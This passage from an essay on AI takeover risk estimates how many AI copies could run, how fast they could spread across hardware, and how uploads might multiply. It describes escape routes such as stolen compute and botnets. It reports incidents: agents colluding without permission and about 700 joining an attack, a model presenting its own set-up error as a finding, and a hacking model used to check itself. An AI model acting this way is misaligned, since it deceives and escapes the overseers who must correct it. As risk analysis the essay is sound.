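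The episode also provides an estimate of what a copy costs. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces, or 13 million per agent if 10,000 agents shared them equally. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at OpenAI's public rate for GPT-6 Astra of $50 per million. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent, which is $7.40 an hour for each. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), although the internal model that did the work may cost more to run than GPT-6 Astra.

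Patel writes that once a firm has one first-rate AI engineer, another copy "costs pennies". That may be true of duplicating the file, but running the copy costs much more, and that cost limits how many copies there can be.

### Counting the copies

The best-known count comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2022, he noted that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI must therefore own or rent enough computers to run a great many copies. To find out how many, divide the computing used in training by the computing that one copy uses in a year:

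copy-years = training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this number of copies with 5–10% of the world's working-age population and with more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

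The division is correct, but its result is in copy-years, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a full year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had 3.65 times as much hardware, which could run about 1.2 billion. Copies can also work day and night. A year has about 8,800 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of them, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees.

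Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains and other biological systems. His figure for the computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Raising only that figure to her central estimate would reduce the count to 32 million. His training figure is about ten times the computing she expected to be available in 2036. He adds that using her central assumptions throughout would make the count higher, because the training estimate would rise too.

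Figures from 2025 provide a check on these assumptions. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. To keep pace with a programmer, GPT-5 therefore needed between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range, so if anything he overestimated the computing power each copy needs.

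His training figure of 10³⁰ operations was much further from anything that existed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10²⁵ operations a day to run its models in 2025. At that pace, 10³⁰ operations would take more than 270 years. Running the 300 million copies would therefore require a future developer with far more hardware than any had in 2025.

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 is about 7 million "digital workers". It starts from the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models probably generated each day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match the output of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a human one. Dividing the 19 trillion by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives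 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

These were workers only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, and it could not do most people's whole jobs. The same measures still give an idea of the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort. Its 130 billion tokens equal over 2,000 years of work at the human rate of thinking, or between 65 and 650 years at GPT-5's rate on software tasks. Over 88 hours, the effort averaged about 35 billion tokens a day, or one five-hundredth of OpenAI's estimated daily output a year earlier. A more capable model probably needs more computing per token, but OpenAI could evidently have run many such efforts at once.

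Other forecasters have made similar estimates. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes Tom Davidson's figures of 3 million parallel copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reached human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computers. Speed and number are partly interchangeable, so the same hardware might instead run 50 million copies at human speed.

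All these counts fall if an AI needs a huge amount of computing per problem to match human experts. If it needed 100 times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same length of human work, Epoch AI's count of 7 million would fall to 70,000. The first AI to reach a new level of skill may well be expensive to run and become numerous only as people find cheaper ways to run it.

### Hardware that already exists

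Karnofsky pictures a developer who finishes a training run and then uses the same machines to run copies of the model. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI divided its computers roughly evenly between running models for customers and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 a larger share had gone to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI had stopped all research at the end of 2025 and used every chip to run models, it would only have doubled the number of copies.

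A new model can still multiply very quickly, because it can run on the chips that ran the old one. When a company releases a model to its customers, it replaces millions of running instances of the previous model within days or weeks. If the new model is the first that can do some dangerous task, the number of AIs able to do it goes from zero to millions without any new chips.

A hardware overhang can make the jump much bigger. Sotala explains that an overhang arises when hardware improves faster than the software for digital minds, so the longer the software takes, the more spare computing power will be available to the first such mind.

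The size of the jump also depends on whose computers the mind can use. Sotala considered an AI that steals computing power by infecting personal computers. The largest botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, had perhaps 350,000 machines. Volunteers in the science project Folding@home were then supplying 10¹⁵ operations per second from 290,000 machines, or about 3.4 billion each. Sotala assumed future computers 100 times as powerful and a mind that needs 10¹³ operations per second. The botnet could then run about 12,000 copies, or 1,200 using Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power a mind needs. The lowest estimate Sotala cites for an upload is 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is more than the whole botnet could supply.

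In 2026 a thief would do better to look for specialized chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It puts OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 at around a tenth or slightly more. An AI that started with all of OpenAI's machines and obtained every other AI chip in the world would therefore multiply its computing power by ten at most, which is 3.3 doublings. Most of those other chips already run other companies' models, and their owners would notice if the models stopped.

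### When the clock starts

The number of copies that can run at once follows from a simple division:

number of copies = available hardware / hardware needed per copy

Once copies of a digital mind fill the available hardware, their number can grow only if the hardware grows or each copy needs less of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling every six months. If the hardware needed per copy also halved each year, the number of copies would grow eightfold a year, doubling every four months. Karnofsky expects AIs to speed up both processes by earning money to rent more machines and researching how to use them more efficiently.

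Filling the existing machines with copies takes far less time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit connection can send in 80 seconds. Each server that receives the file can pass it on, so the number of servers with a copy could double every 80 seconds. Starting from one server, the file could reach about 65,000 in 16 rounds, or about 21 minutes. That is enough to cover the roughly 480,000 H100s, in servers of eight, that OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025.

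Suppose, more cautiously, that going from one copy to 7 million takes a day, and that the hardware then doubles every six months. The same history can have two quite different descriptions:

| Clock starts | Copies at the start | Doubling time on the first day | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first copy runs | 1 | About an hour | Six months |
| When the hardware is full | 7 million | Six months | Six months |

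The population of copies doubles almost 23 times in the first day, which looks like a foom. After that, it is large but grows about as fast as the AI industry. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether to call this a foom, depending on whether they start measuring at the first copy or a day later.

The choice matters when people use the early figures to predict the later ones. Suppose the copies would become dangerous at 28 million, four times as many as the hardware can run. An observer who took the first day's doubling time as a growth rate would expect them to reach that number two hours after filling the hardware, but they would need a year. If a million copies were enough to be dangerous, they would pass that number on the first day, and slow growth afterwards would not make them safe. So the most useful things to know about copying are how many copies the existing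 hardware can run and whether that many would be dangerous.

In the earlier arithmetic, copying is growth towards a ceiling. It reaches the ceiling so quickly that the time hardly matters, even to a company that aims to investigate a serious alert and stop the activity within an hour. The ceiling then rises as fast as people, or AIs, can build chips and improve software. For most purposes, then, it makes sense to count the copies that fit on hardware an AI already controls as part of its starting power, and copies that need hardware it must first buy, rent or steal as part of its growth.

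Kruel asked AI researchers how likely a human-level AI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, was to modify itself into a massively superhuman intelligence within hours, within days or within five years. In 2012 Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, answered "very near zero" to all three. He thought of intelligence as a combination of knowledge and processing power. In his view, the AI could keep gathering knowledge but would run short of processing power, which it could not increase by rewriting itself.

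Demski then gave different figures for an AI that could copy itself or otherwise gain processing power: 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. The five-year figure rose from almost nothing, while the chance of a rise within hours stayed tiny. Demski offered no calculation for these guesses, but they fit an AI that has to acquire most of its hardware after it starts, which takes years rather than hours. An AI that began in a large data centre, with permission to use the machines, would already have much of that hardware on its first day.

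## Whether being digital is an advantage in itself

An AI that starts in a large data centre owes much of its power to the data centre, and can do nothing without machines to run on. Some sceptics about foom argue more generally that running on a computer gives a mind no automatic advantage over people, because each supposed benefit depends on something else, such as money, knowledge or the type of task. If they are right, we can predict little about a mind's starting power, or how fast that power will grow, just from knowing that it is software.

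### What copies cost

Each copy of an AI or upload needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for both. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel used antimatter to show that something can be possible but impractical. Physicists know how to make antimatter, and half a gram would explode with the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but by Kruel's figure it would take two billion years to make that much.

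Copies cost far less than that. The Navier–Stokes agents cost about $7.40 an hour each at list prices, so running one nonstop for a year would cost about $65,000, and running a million would cost $65 billion. Sotala describes Hanson's argument that people would keep copying a worker as long as each new copy earned more than it cost to run, until competition pushed the copies' wages down to the price of the hardware. Copies doing paid work can therefore support themselves, but only while there is demand for the work. An AI that wanted a million copies to plan a coup would have to fund them some other way, because planning a coup brings in no revenue.

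Human workers are expensive too. For $65,000, an employer gets more than four times as many hours from an agent as from an employee on that salary. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. The same issue's upper estimate of the number of AI agents that could soon exist is nearly two billion, but this assumes that they run on cheap models, which are presumably less able than the best ones.

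The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. No country can enlarge its educated workforce at that pace. Cost limits how many copies can run at once, but that limit is rising quickly. An AI that stole its computing power would avoid that cost, though it would have to keep the owners from noticing.

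### Access without understanding

A digital mind is better placed than a human to improve itself because it can read and change its own code or weights. But being able to read a trillion weights isn't enough to know which ones to change, just as having a brain isn't enough to know how to improve it.

Kruel imagined a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer and given a detailed explanation of how his own mind works, along with the resources to understand it. Kruel still doubted that the mathematician could make himself superhumanly intelligent. He would have to find better algorithms among an enormous number of worse ones, with nothing to show him where to look, since "unknown unknowns are not signposted." Running faster would speed up his search without helping him choose where to look.

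The example of the Babylonian mathematician is a good argument against the idea that speed alone is enough, but it applies less well to a modern AI. The mathematician lacks algebraic notation, calculus and some 4,000 years of other people's results, while an AI trained on the world's books and papers begins with most of what they contain.

An AI can also improve without understanding itself, by the trial and error with altered copies that Sotala describes. Ordinary training already works this way, in that nobody knows what each of a large network's weights does, but the training procedure can still calculate and make small changes that reduce the network's errors. Improving without understanding takes a great deal of computing and a reliable way to measure success. Improvement in a mind's strategic ability is much harder to measure than improvement in predicting text. A mind could also damage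 itself. Sotala describes an upload that relieves its distress about dying friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive, and then no longer wants to fix the problem.

How much a digital mind benefits from access to its own workings depends partly on its design. Sotala notes that engineers could build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might read its own design documents, while an upload would have only a copy of a brain that nobody designed. The benefit also depends on what intelligence is. If a compact theory can explain intelligence, as relativity explains gravity, an AI that found the theory might improve quickly. If intelligence is more like a collection of separate tricks, each improvement might help with only one of them.

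Kruel argued that self-understanding weakens the case for danger. An AI that could predict the effects of changes to itself would need methods for analysing minds like its own. Its makers could use the same methods to find out what it was planning. This is a reasonable argument that a self-improving AI would find it hard to keep secrets, but it assumes that the makers get the methods in time and use them.

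*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) came close to testing the Babylonian case. Owen and Bye asked whether leading AI models could invent a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, which lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

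The comparison is harsh on the models because Owen and Bye chose a technique that had worked, while other researchers looking for improvements at the same time presumably found nothing as good. It also covers only one technique. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can make major discoveries with enough computing power, at least in mathematics. So Kruel was right that computing power doesn't guarantee a conceptual breakthrough, but he was too quick to doubt that it could help produce one.

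### A thousand copies on one task

Nine women can't make a baby in one month, and a thousand copies of an AI can't finish every task a thousand times sooner. Some steps have to wait for the result of the step before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the consequences in 1967. If copies can share a fraction f of a task and the rest must happen in sequence, then n copies finish sooner than one copy by this factor:

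speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a research project would take one AI 100 days, and ten of those days go to steps that must happen in sequence. Ten copies can divide the other 90 days of work and finish it in nine, so the project takes 19 days. A hundred copies need 10.9 days, and a thousand need just under 10.1. The sequential steps still take ten days however many copies there are, so copying can't make the project more than ten times faster.

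| Share of the task that must run in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

This is why the number of copies is a poor measure of power. In the 100-day project, going from one copy to two makes the work 82% faster, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 makes it less than half a percent faster. Copies that doubled every hour would look like a foom to anyone counting them, even though the project hardly sped up. The formula also overstates these gains, because it ignores the time copies spend dividing up the work, sending messages and combining the results.

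Amdahl's law applies to one task of a fixed size. Sotala cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that most of the extra work can be shared. If a thousand copies spend ten days on the sequential steps and then 90 days working in parallel, they do in 100 days what would take one copy about 90,000 days, so they get about 900 times as much done in the same time. OpenAI's mathematics effort gained from copying partly in this way, since its agents worked on several problems at once.

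Copying itself therefore helps an AI seeking power more when it needs many separate successes than when it needs one long chain of steps. Copies can easily divide the work of breaking into thousands of poorly protected computers, but building a chip factory is harder to divide because the concrete has to set before the machines go in.

Running each copy faster can shorten sequential work, which adding copies can't do. If an AI thinks ten times as fast, the ten days of sequential steps shrink to one, provided the steps consist of thinking. Sotala calculates that even a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Organizations can hire more people but can't make any of them think ten times as fast, so speed is a more distinctive advantage than numbers. The size of this advantage can also change. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos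 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, released only months earlier. A 30% speedup would raise the limit in the 100-day project from tenfold to thirteenfold.

Faster thinking is subject to a version of Amdahl's limit. Kruel pointed towards this when he imagined speeding up all of Babylonian society instead of one mathematician, and asked how many of its insights would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose the Babylonians spent a tenth of their time waiting for crops, furnaces and planets. Even if they thought a million times faster, they would need about 400 years to make 4,000 years of progress.

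### Shared mistakes and common aims

If three people independently check a document and each overlooks 10% of the mistakes, all three will overlook the same mistake only one time in a thousand. Now suppose the checkers are copies of one AI, and half of what each overlooks is due to a blind spot they all share. Together, the three copies still miss just over 5% of the mistakes, and even a thousand copies would miss at least 5%.

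Real copies probably fall somewhere between these cases, because a language model's output is partly random and two copies given the same question often answer differently. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that copies share weaknesses. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, used AI to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had behaved around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. The models that did the analysis were similar to the agents, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous". Shared blind spots could explain this, but an unrelated model might have been just as easy to persuade.

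*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a related problem. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work, and on research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a thousand copies start with the same familiar idea and approve of the result, they explore little more than one copy would.

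Kruel thought that discovery needs many people trying unpromising things. Benoît Mandelbrot's work on fractals, for instance, later gave film-makers a way to generate artificial landscapes, a use nobody could have foreseen. Kruel argued that a single AI with one simple goal would lack the variety of motives that leads people to pursue such work.

Developers can supply some variety by giving copies different instructions, as OpenAI did when it told some groups to prove what others were trying to disprove. They can also mix models from different companies or train copies on different material. More varied copies are less likely to fail together, but they also have less reason to agree and are less likely to co-operate.

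Even identical minds may want different outcomes. If Yvain's traveller in Rome copied himself and each wanted to be emperor, they would be rivals from the start, but they would be allies if both wanted the same third person on the throne. So co-operation depends on whether a mind's goals refer to itself. It may also weaken over time, as copies that do different jobs learn different things and perhaps come to disagree about what to do.

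Large groups of AI agents can already work together. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to write a working operating system for a laptop, starting from an empty folder. Its developers had asked for this, but agents can also coordinate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated when they weren't supposed to, and that about 700 had joined an attack.

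That answers the claim that copies could not co-operate, though it is unclear how long they would if their interests conflicted. Copies also share weaknesses, so a defender who finds a way to deceive or stop one can probably use it on the others, whereas an army of a million people has no single flaw that affects every soldier.

### People have computers too

Comparing an AI with an unaided person makes the AI look stronger than it is, because its opponents would have computers too. Kruel asked whether an AI that had absorbed all human knowledge would really be vastly superior to "human society and their expert systems", meaning programs that apply specialists' knowledge. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, adds that each year without a foom leaves people with better AI, so a new AI has to outdo a more capable civilization.

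OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an estimate of how much people can gain from coding agents. It describes a survey that asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For a team of ten, that means preferring six people with agents to ten without, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. This is an opinion, but it comes from people who use the agents every day.

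The main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models still came mostly from its staff, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, while some of those working on the first stage said they had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI also found that the agents' success rate when working alone ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users, so for now it seems best for people and agents to work together.

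Epoch AI's tests support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six leading models in October on the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which Hong and colleagues count as a failure because a manager would reject or send back work of that quality. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models instead of a mistake in its own set-up.

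But the results are changing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was so good at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the tests and now partly automates it. By November, Fable 5.2 was meeting 82% of the requirements, although none of the six models that Hong tested reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but met an average of 65% of the requirements, so models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in how useful they are at work.

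If an AI needs a person to catch its mistakes, people with AI will beat AI alone. But AI may not always need that help. Suppose people do a tenth of the work in a partnership, mostly by checking and deciding, and the AI does the rest. By Amdahl's law, the partnership can never work more than ten times as fast as it did at first, however fast the AI becomes. An AI able to do the last tenth itself would escape that limit. Going from 90% to 100% of a job could then matter more than all the progress before it, and being digital would become a much bigger advantage without any change in the hardware.

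People could let their own AIs do the checking, but that works only if the AIs are on their side. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because analyzing it manually in the time available was "completely infeasible". They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident that they would have caught one. So the AIs counted as a human advantage in this comparison might include copies of the AI they are supposed to check.

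### Whether brains are already near the limit

Yudkowsky believes that biology is a bad way to build a thinking machine, which would give a digital mind a large and automatic advantage. In passages quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature, and argues that its software must also be far from ideal. He adds that a chip can carry out a billion sequential steps per second, while a neuron manages perhaps a hundred. He thinks a skilled designer could use that difference to build general intelligence with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

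Cannell disputes all of this. He thinks the brain is close to *Pareto efficient*, given what it is made of and how little energy it uses. A design is Pareto efficient if improving any one feature makes another worse. For example, bigger wings give an aeroplane more lift but also more drag at high speed.

His energy argument starts from a brain that performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on 10 watts:

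energy per operation = 10 watts / 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules

A machine a million times more efficient would use 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. That is roughly 30 times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But a reliable operation needs more than the minimum, and Cannell holds that one doing the work of a synapse would need more than 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but Cannell expects them to be slower, bulkier or more prone to errors.

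Cannell also rejects the argument that speed gives digital minds an advantage. A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and doing one step at a time would leave nearly all of them idle. The AI systems closest to human ability do enormous numbers of operations at once, much as brains do. He also argues that evolution and human engineers independently arrived at similar learning methods, and that this makes it unlikely that vastly better learning software remains to be found.

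Even if Cannell is right about the energy, a digital mind can be less efficient than a human brain and still far more powerful, as long as someone pays for the electricity. Evolution had to build a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on food, whereas a company can expand a data centre by adding buildings. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains at 10 watts each. If its chips were a thousand times less efficient than brain tissue, it would have the computing power of 10,000 brains.

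Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it used 5,000 specialized chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it learned no more from each game than a human would. That is a good answer to the claim that AlphaZero learned more efficiently, but it doesn't make the program any easier to beat. Cannell's better argument is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas an AI learning to run a war or a laboratory can't practice millions of times in simulations that match reality.

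Sotala cites a theoretical estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could carry out 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is 10²⁶ times Cannell's figure for the brain. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, so the estimate mainly shows that basic physics allows computers more powerful than human brains. Sotala's evidence about software has more practical value. On one production-planning benchmark, better algorithms made computers about 43,000 times faster between 1988 and 2003, while better hardware made them only about 1,000 times faster. The gain from algorithms is huge for a single problem, but it amounts to about one doubling a year.

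Cannell allows that AI could surpass people. He considers a fast foom, a jump of many orders of magnitude within days, possible but unlikely, partly because suitable chips are scarce. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million of them, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He also estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level would take about ten times as many. At the top of that range, the first step beyond human level would take all the world's suitable chips more than a week.

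Cannell's figures date from when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and the hardware shortage has eased a great deal since. The world now has the equivalent of 20 million H100s. The same step would take about 14 hours on all of them, or six days on a tenth of them, roughly the share OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if training needed the 10³⁰ operations that Karnofsky assumed, it would take about 19 months on all 20 million. The growth in hardware has weakened this part of Cannell's argument but hasn't settled the question, because nobody knows how much computing a much more capable mind would need.

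### What comes with being digital

Every digital mind has some advantages, regardless of its intelligence. It can be copied exactly, move across a network, stop and restart without harm, and survive the loss of any one machine.

Everything else depends on circumstances. Sotala, who catalogues digital advantages, writes that faster and broader thinking needs better hardware, large numbers of copies need enough machines to run them, and nearly all the other benefits need minds that are easy to modify. Extra copies help most when the work divides easily, and extra speed helps most when the work doesn't have to wait for physical processes. Co-operation among copies depends on the goals that training has given them.

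The objection is therefore much stronger against an AI that escaped onto a few stolen computers than against one whose copies a large company had trained to work together and deployed on tasks that suit copies.

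## Uploads: human ability at the start, growth by copying

An upload is the simplest case for separating the danger of being digital from the danger of being clever, because it starts with exactly the abilities of the person whose brain was scanned. One upload running at normal speed is therefore about as dangerous as that person with an internet connection. To become more dangerous, it has to run faster, multiply or change.

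### Hanson's contract lawyer

Robin Hanson worked out the economics of uploads in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before he debated foom with Yudkowsky. He supposed that people learn to copy a brain into software before they can write software as intelligent as a person. Copying might come first because it takes less understanding. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it uses. Engineers might likewise reproduce a brain once they had good models of its small parts, such as neurons and synapses, without knowing how those parts together produce a mind.

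Copies of an upload don't need to be raised. Hanson concluded that uploads, which he later called ems, could multiply as fast as lenders could finance them and factories could build their hardware. In his example, somebody offers to lend a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer the money to buy its hardware. She agrees because the copy would earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. The same offer makes sense for more copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls nearly to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, many of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs, and much of the profession might consist of copies of one person.

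A few willing uploads are enough to bring this about, even if most refuse. Lenders would seek out capable people who value life even when it is hard or short, and those people would leave the most copies. Hanson expected this selection to change the whole population's values quickly. He also listed some factors that would slow the process. Workers learn most jobs from colleagues, which takes time, and early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would face competition sooner than janitors.

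Total wealth would rise while wages fell, and Hanson thought that people who owned shares or property could stop working and still grow richer. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a response to his later book *The Age of Em*, calls this too optimistic, arguing that very clever uploads would find a way to take the income from those assets too.

Hanson considered the possibility of an upload revolt in 1994. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they acted together, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and blond people might be the next victims. He added that segregated groups, such as slaves, have often rebelled, so the safest policy is to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. The advice is sensible, but the comparison understates the danger because uploads, unlike short people, could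 double their numbers in a few months and could all be copies of a handful of individuals.

### When each copy pays for the next

Suppose a copy earns $100,000 a year, costs $20,000 a year to run and needs $50,000 of hardware. It makes a profit of $80,000 a year, which buys hardware for 1.6 more copies. If all the copies reinvest their whole profit as they earn it, their number doubles in about five months:

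doubling time = 0.693 × hardware cost / yearly profit = 0.693 × $50,000 / $80,000 = 0.43 years

(The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The first copy would need seven and a half months to save up for a second, but a large group buys machines all the time, so its doubling time is close to five months. Growing from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings, or nearly nine years. A company that could afford 1,000 copies at the start would reach a million in a little over four years.

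Running the copies faster hardly changes this. An upload at double speed does twice the work, but it also needs about twice the hardware. Falling wages matter much more:

| Yearly earnings per copy | Yearly profit per copy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $80,000 | 5 months |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | 10 months |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | 21 months |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | 7 years |
| $20,000 | None | Never |

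Scarce chips would also slow the growth of uploads. If demand from uploads doubled the price of hardware, their doubling time would double. Once uploads were using most of the world's chips, they could multiply only as fast as the industry made more.

These invented figures are also very generous. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that a detailed emulation of one human brain would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The memo puts its top speed at about five times human speed. An upload working at that speed day and night would do the work of 22 full-time employees, worth $2.2 million a year at the salary in the example. Each new copy would add to the losses, and all the world's AI chips could run only about 1,000 copies.

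Hanson had assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the memo's figure is at least 3 × 10¹⁷. His figure matches Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's cognitive work rather than simulate its biology. A single H100 can perform about that many neural-network operations per second, and renting one for a year at $2 an hour costs $17,500, close to the running cost in the example. The five-month doubling time is therefore plausible only if somebody makes uploads about 20,000 times cheaper, perhaps by training a neural network to imitate one. The memo includes a guess that such a network could imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, with much less confidence that it could imitate how their thoughts and beliefs change over months.

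### Copies that accept deletion

Hanson's lawyers compete for work even when they are copies of the same woman. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would instead favour *superorganisms*, by which he meant groups of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Members of such a group would accept deletion, so it could keep replacing tired workers with fresh copies. Shulman thought this might make it several times as productive on short tasks. In the example, ordinary uploads stop multiplying once each earns only $20,000. A superorganism that got twice as much work out of each copy would still make $20,000 profit per copy and double every 21 months. As it grew, it would push the wage below what ordinary uploads need to pay for their hardware.

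Shulman cites a survey of philosophers as evidence that some people would accept deletion. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. This is weak support, because someone could believe they would survive as their replacement and still refuse to die so that a sibling copy can carry on. But Shulman also points to soldiers who give their lives for their country, and competition would need only a few such people to start with.

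Deletion would also keep copies loyal. A government could test one upload exhaustively, save it and use billions of copies to staff its army, police and civil service. There could be as many officials as other residents. Each copy would work for a short time before the government deleted it and started a fresh one, so none would have long enough to change its mind.

Shulman imagines a war between two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose 90% of its copies and replace them as it built new hardware. Replacing them would take 3.3 doublings, or 17 months at the five-month rate, though Shulman thought an economy of uploads might double every few weeks. The fear of retaliation might therefore not deter a superorganism.

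The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two suspicious states could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, and restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they couldn't pass on military secrets. Shulman thought such arrangements could eventually unite many superorganisms into a single world power. That power might prevent ruinous competition among uploads, or become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

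### One person against the world

In an exchange on LessWrong, one writer claimed that he could probably take over the world in one to ten years if he were an upload with many copies, each thinking ten times as fast as he did. Ten years at that speed would give each copy a century of experience, the same time Bugmaster had allowed the engineer in Rome. The writer thought a versatile team of competent people could do it in under six months.

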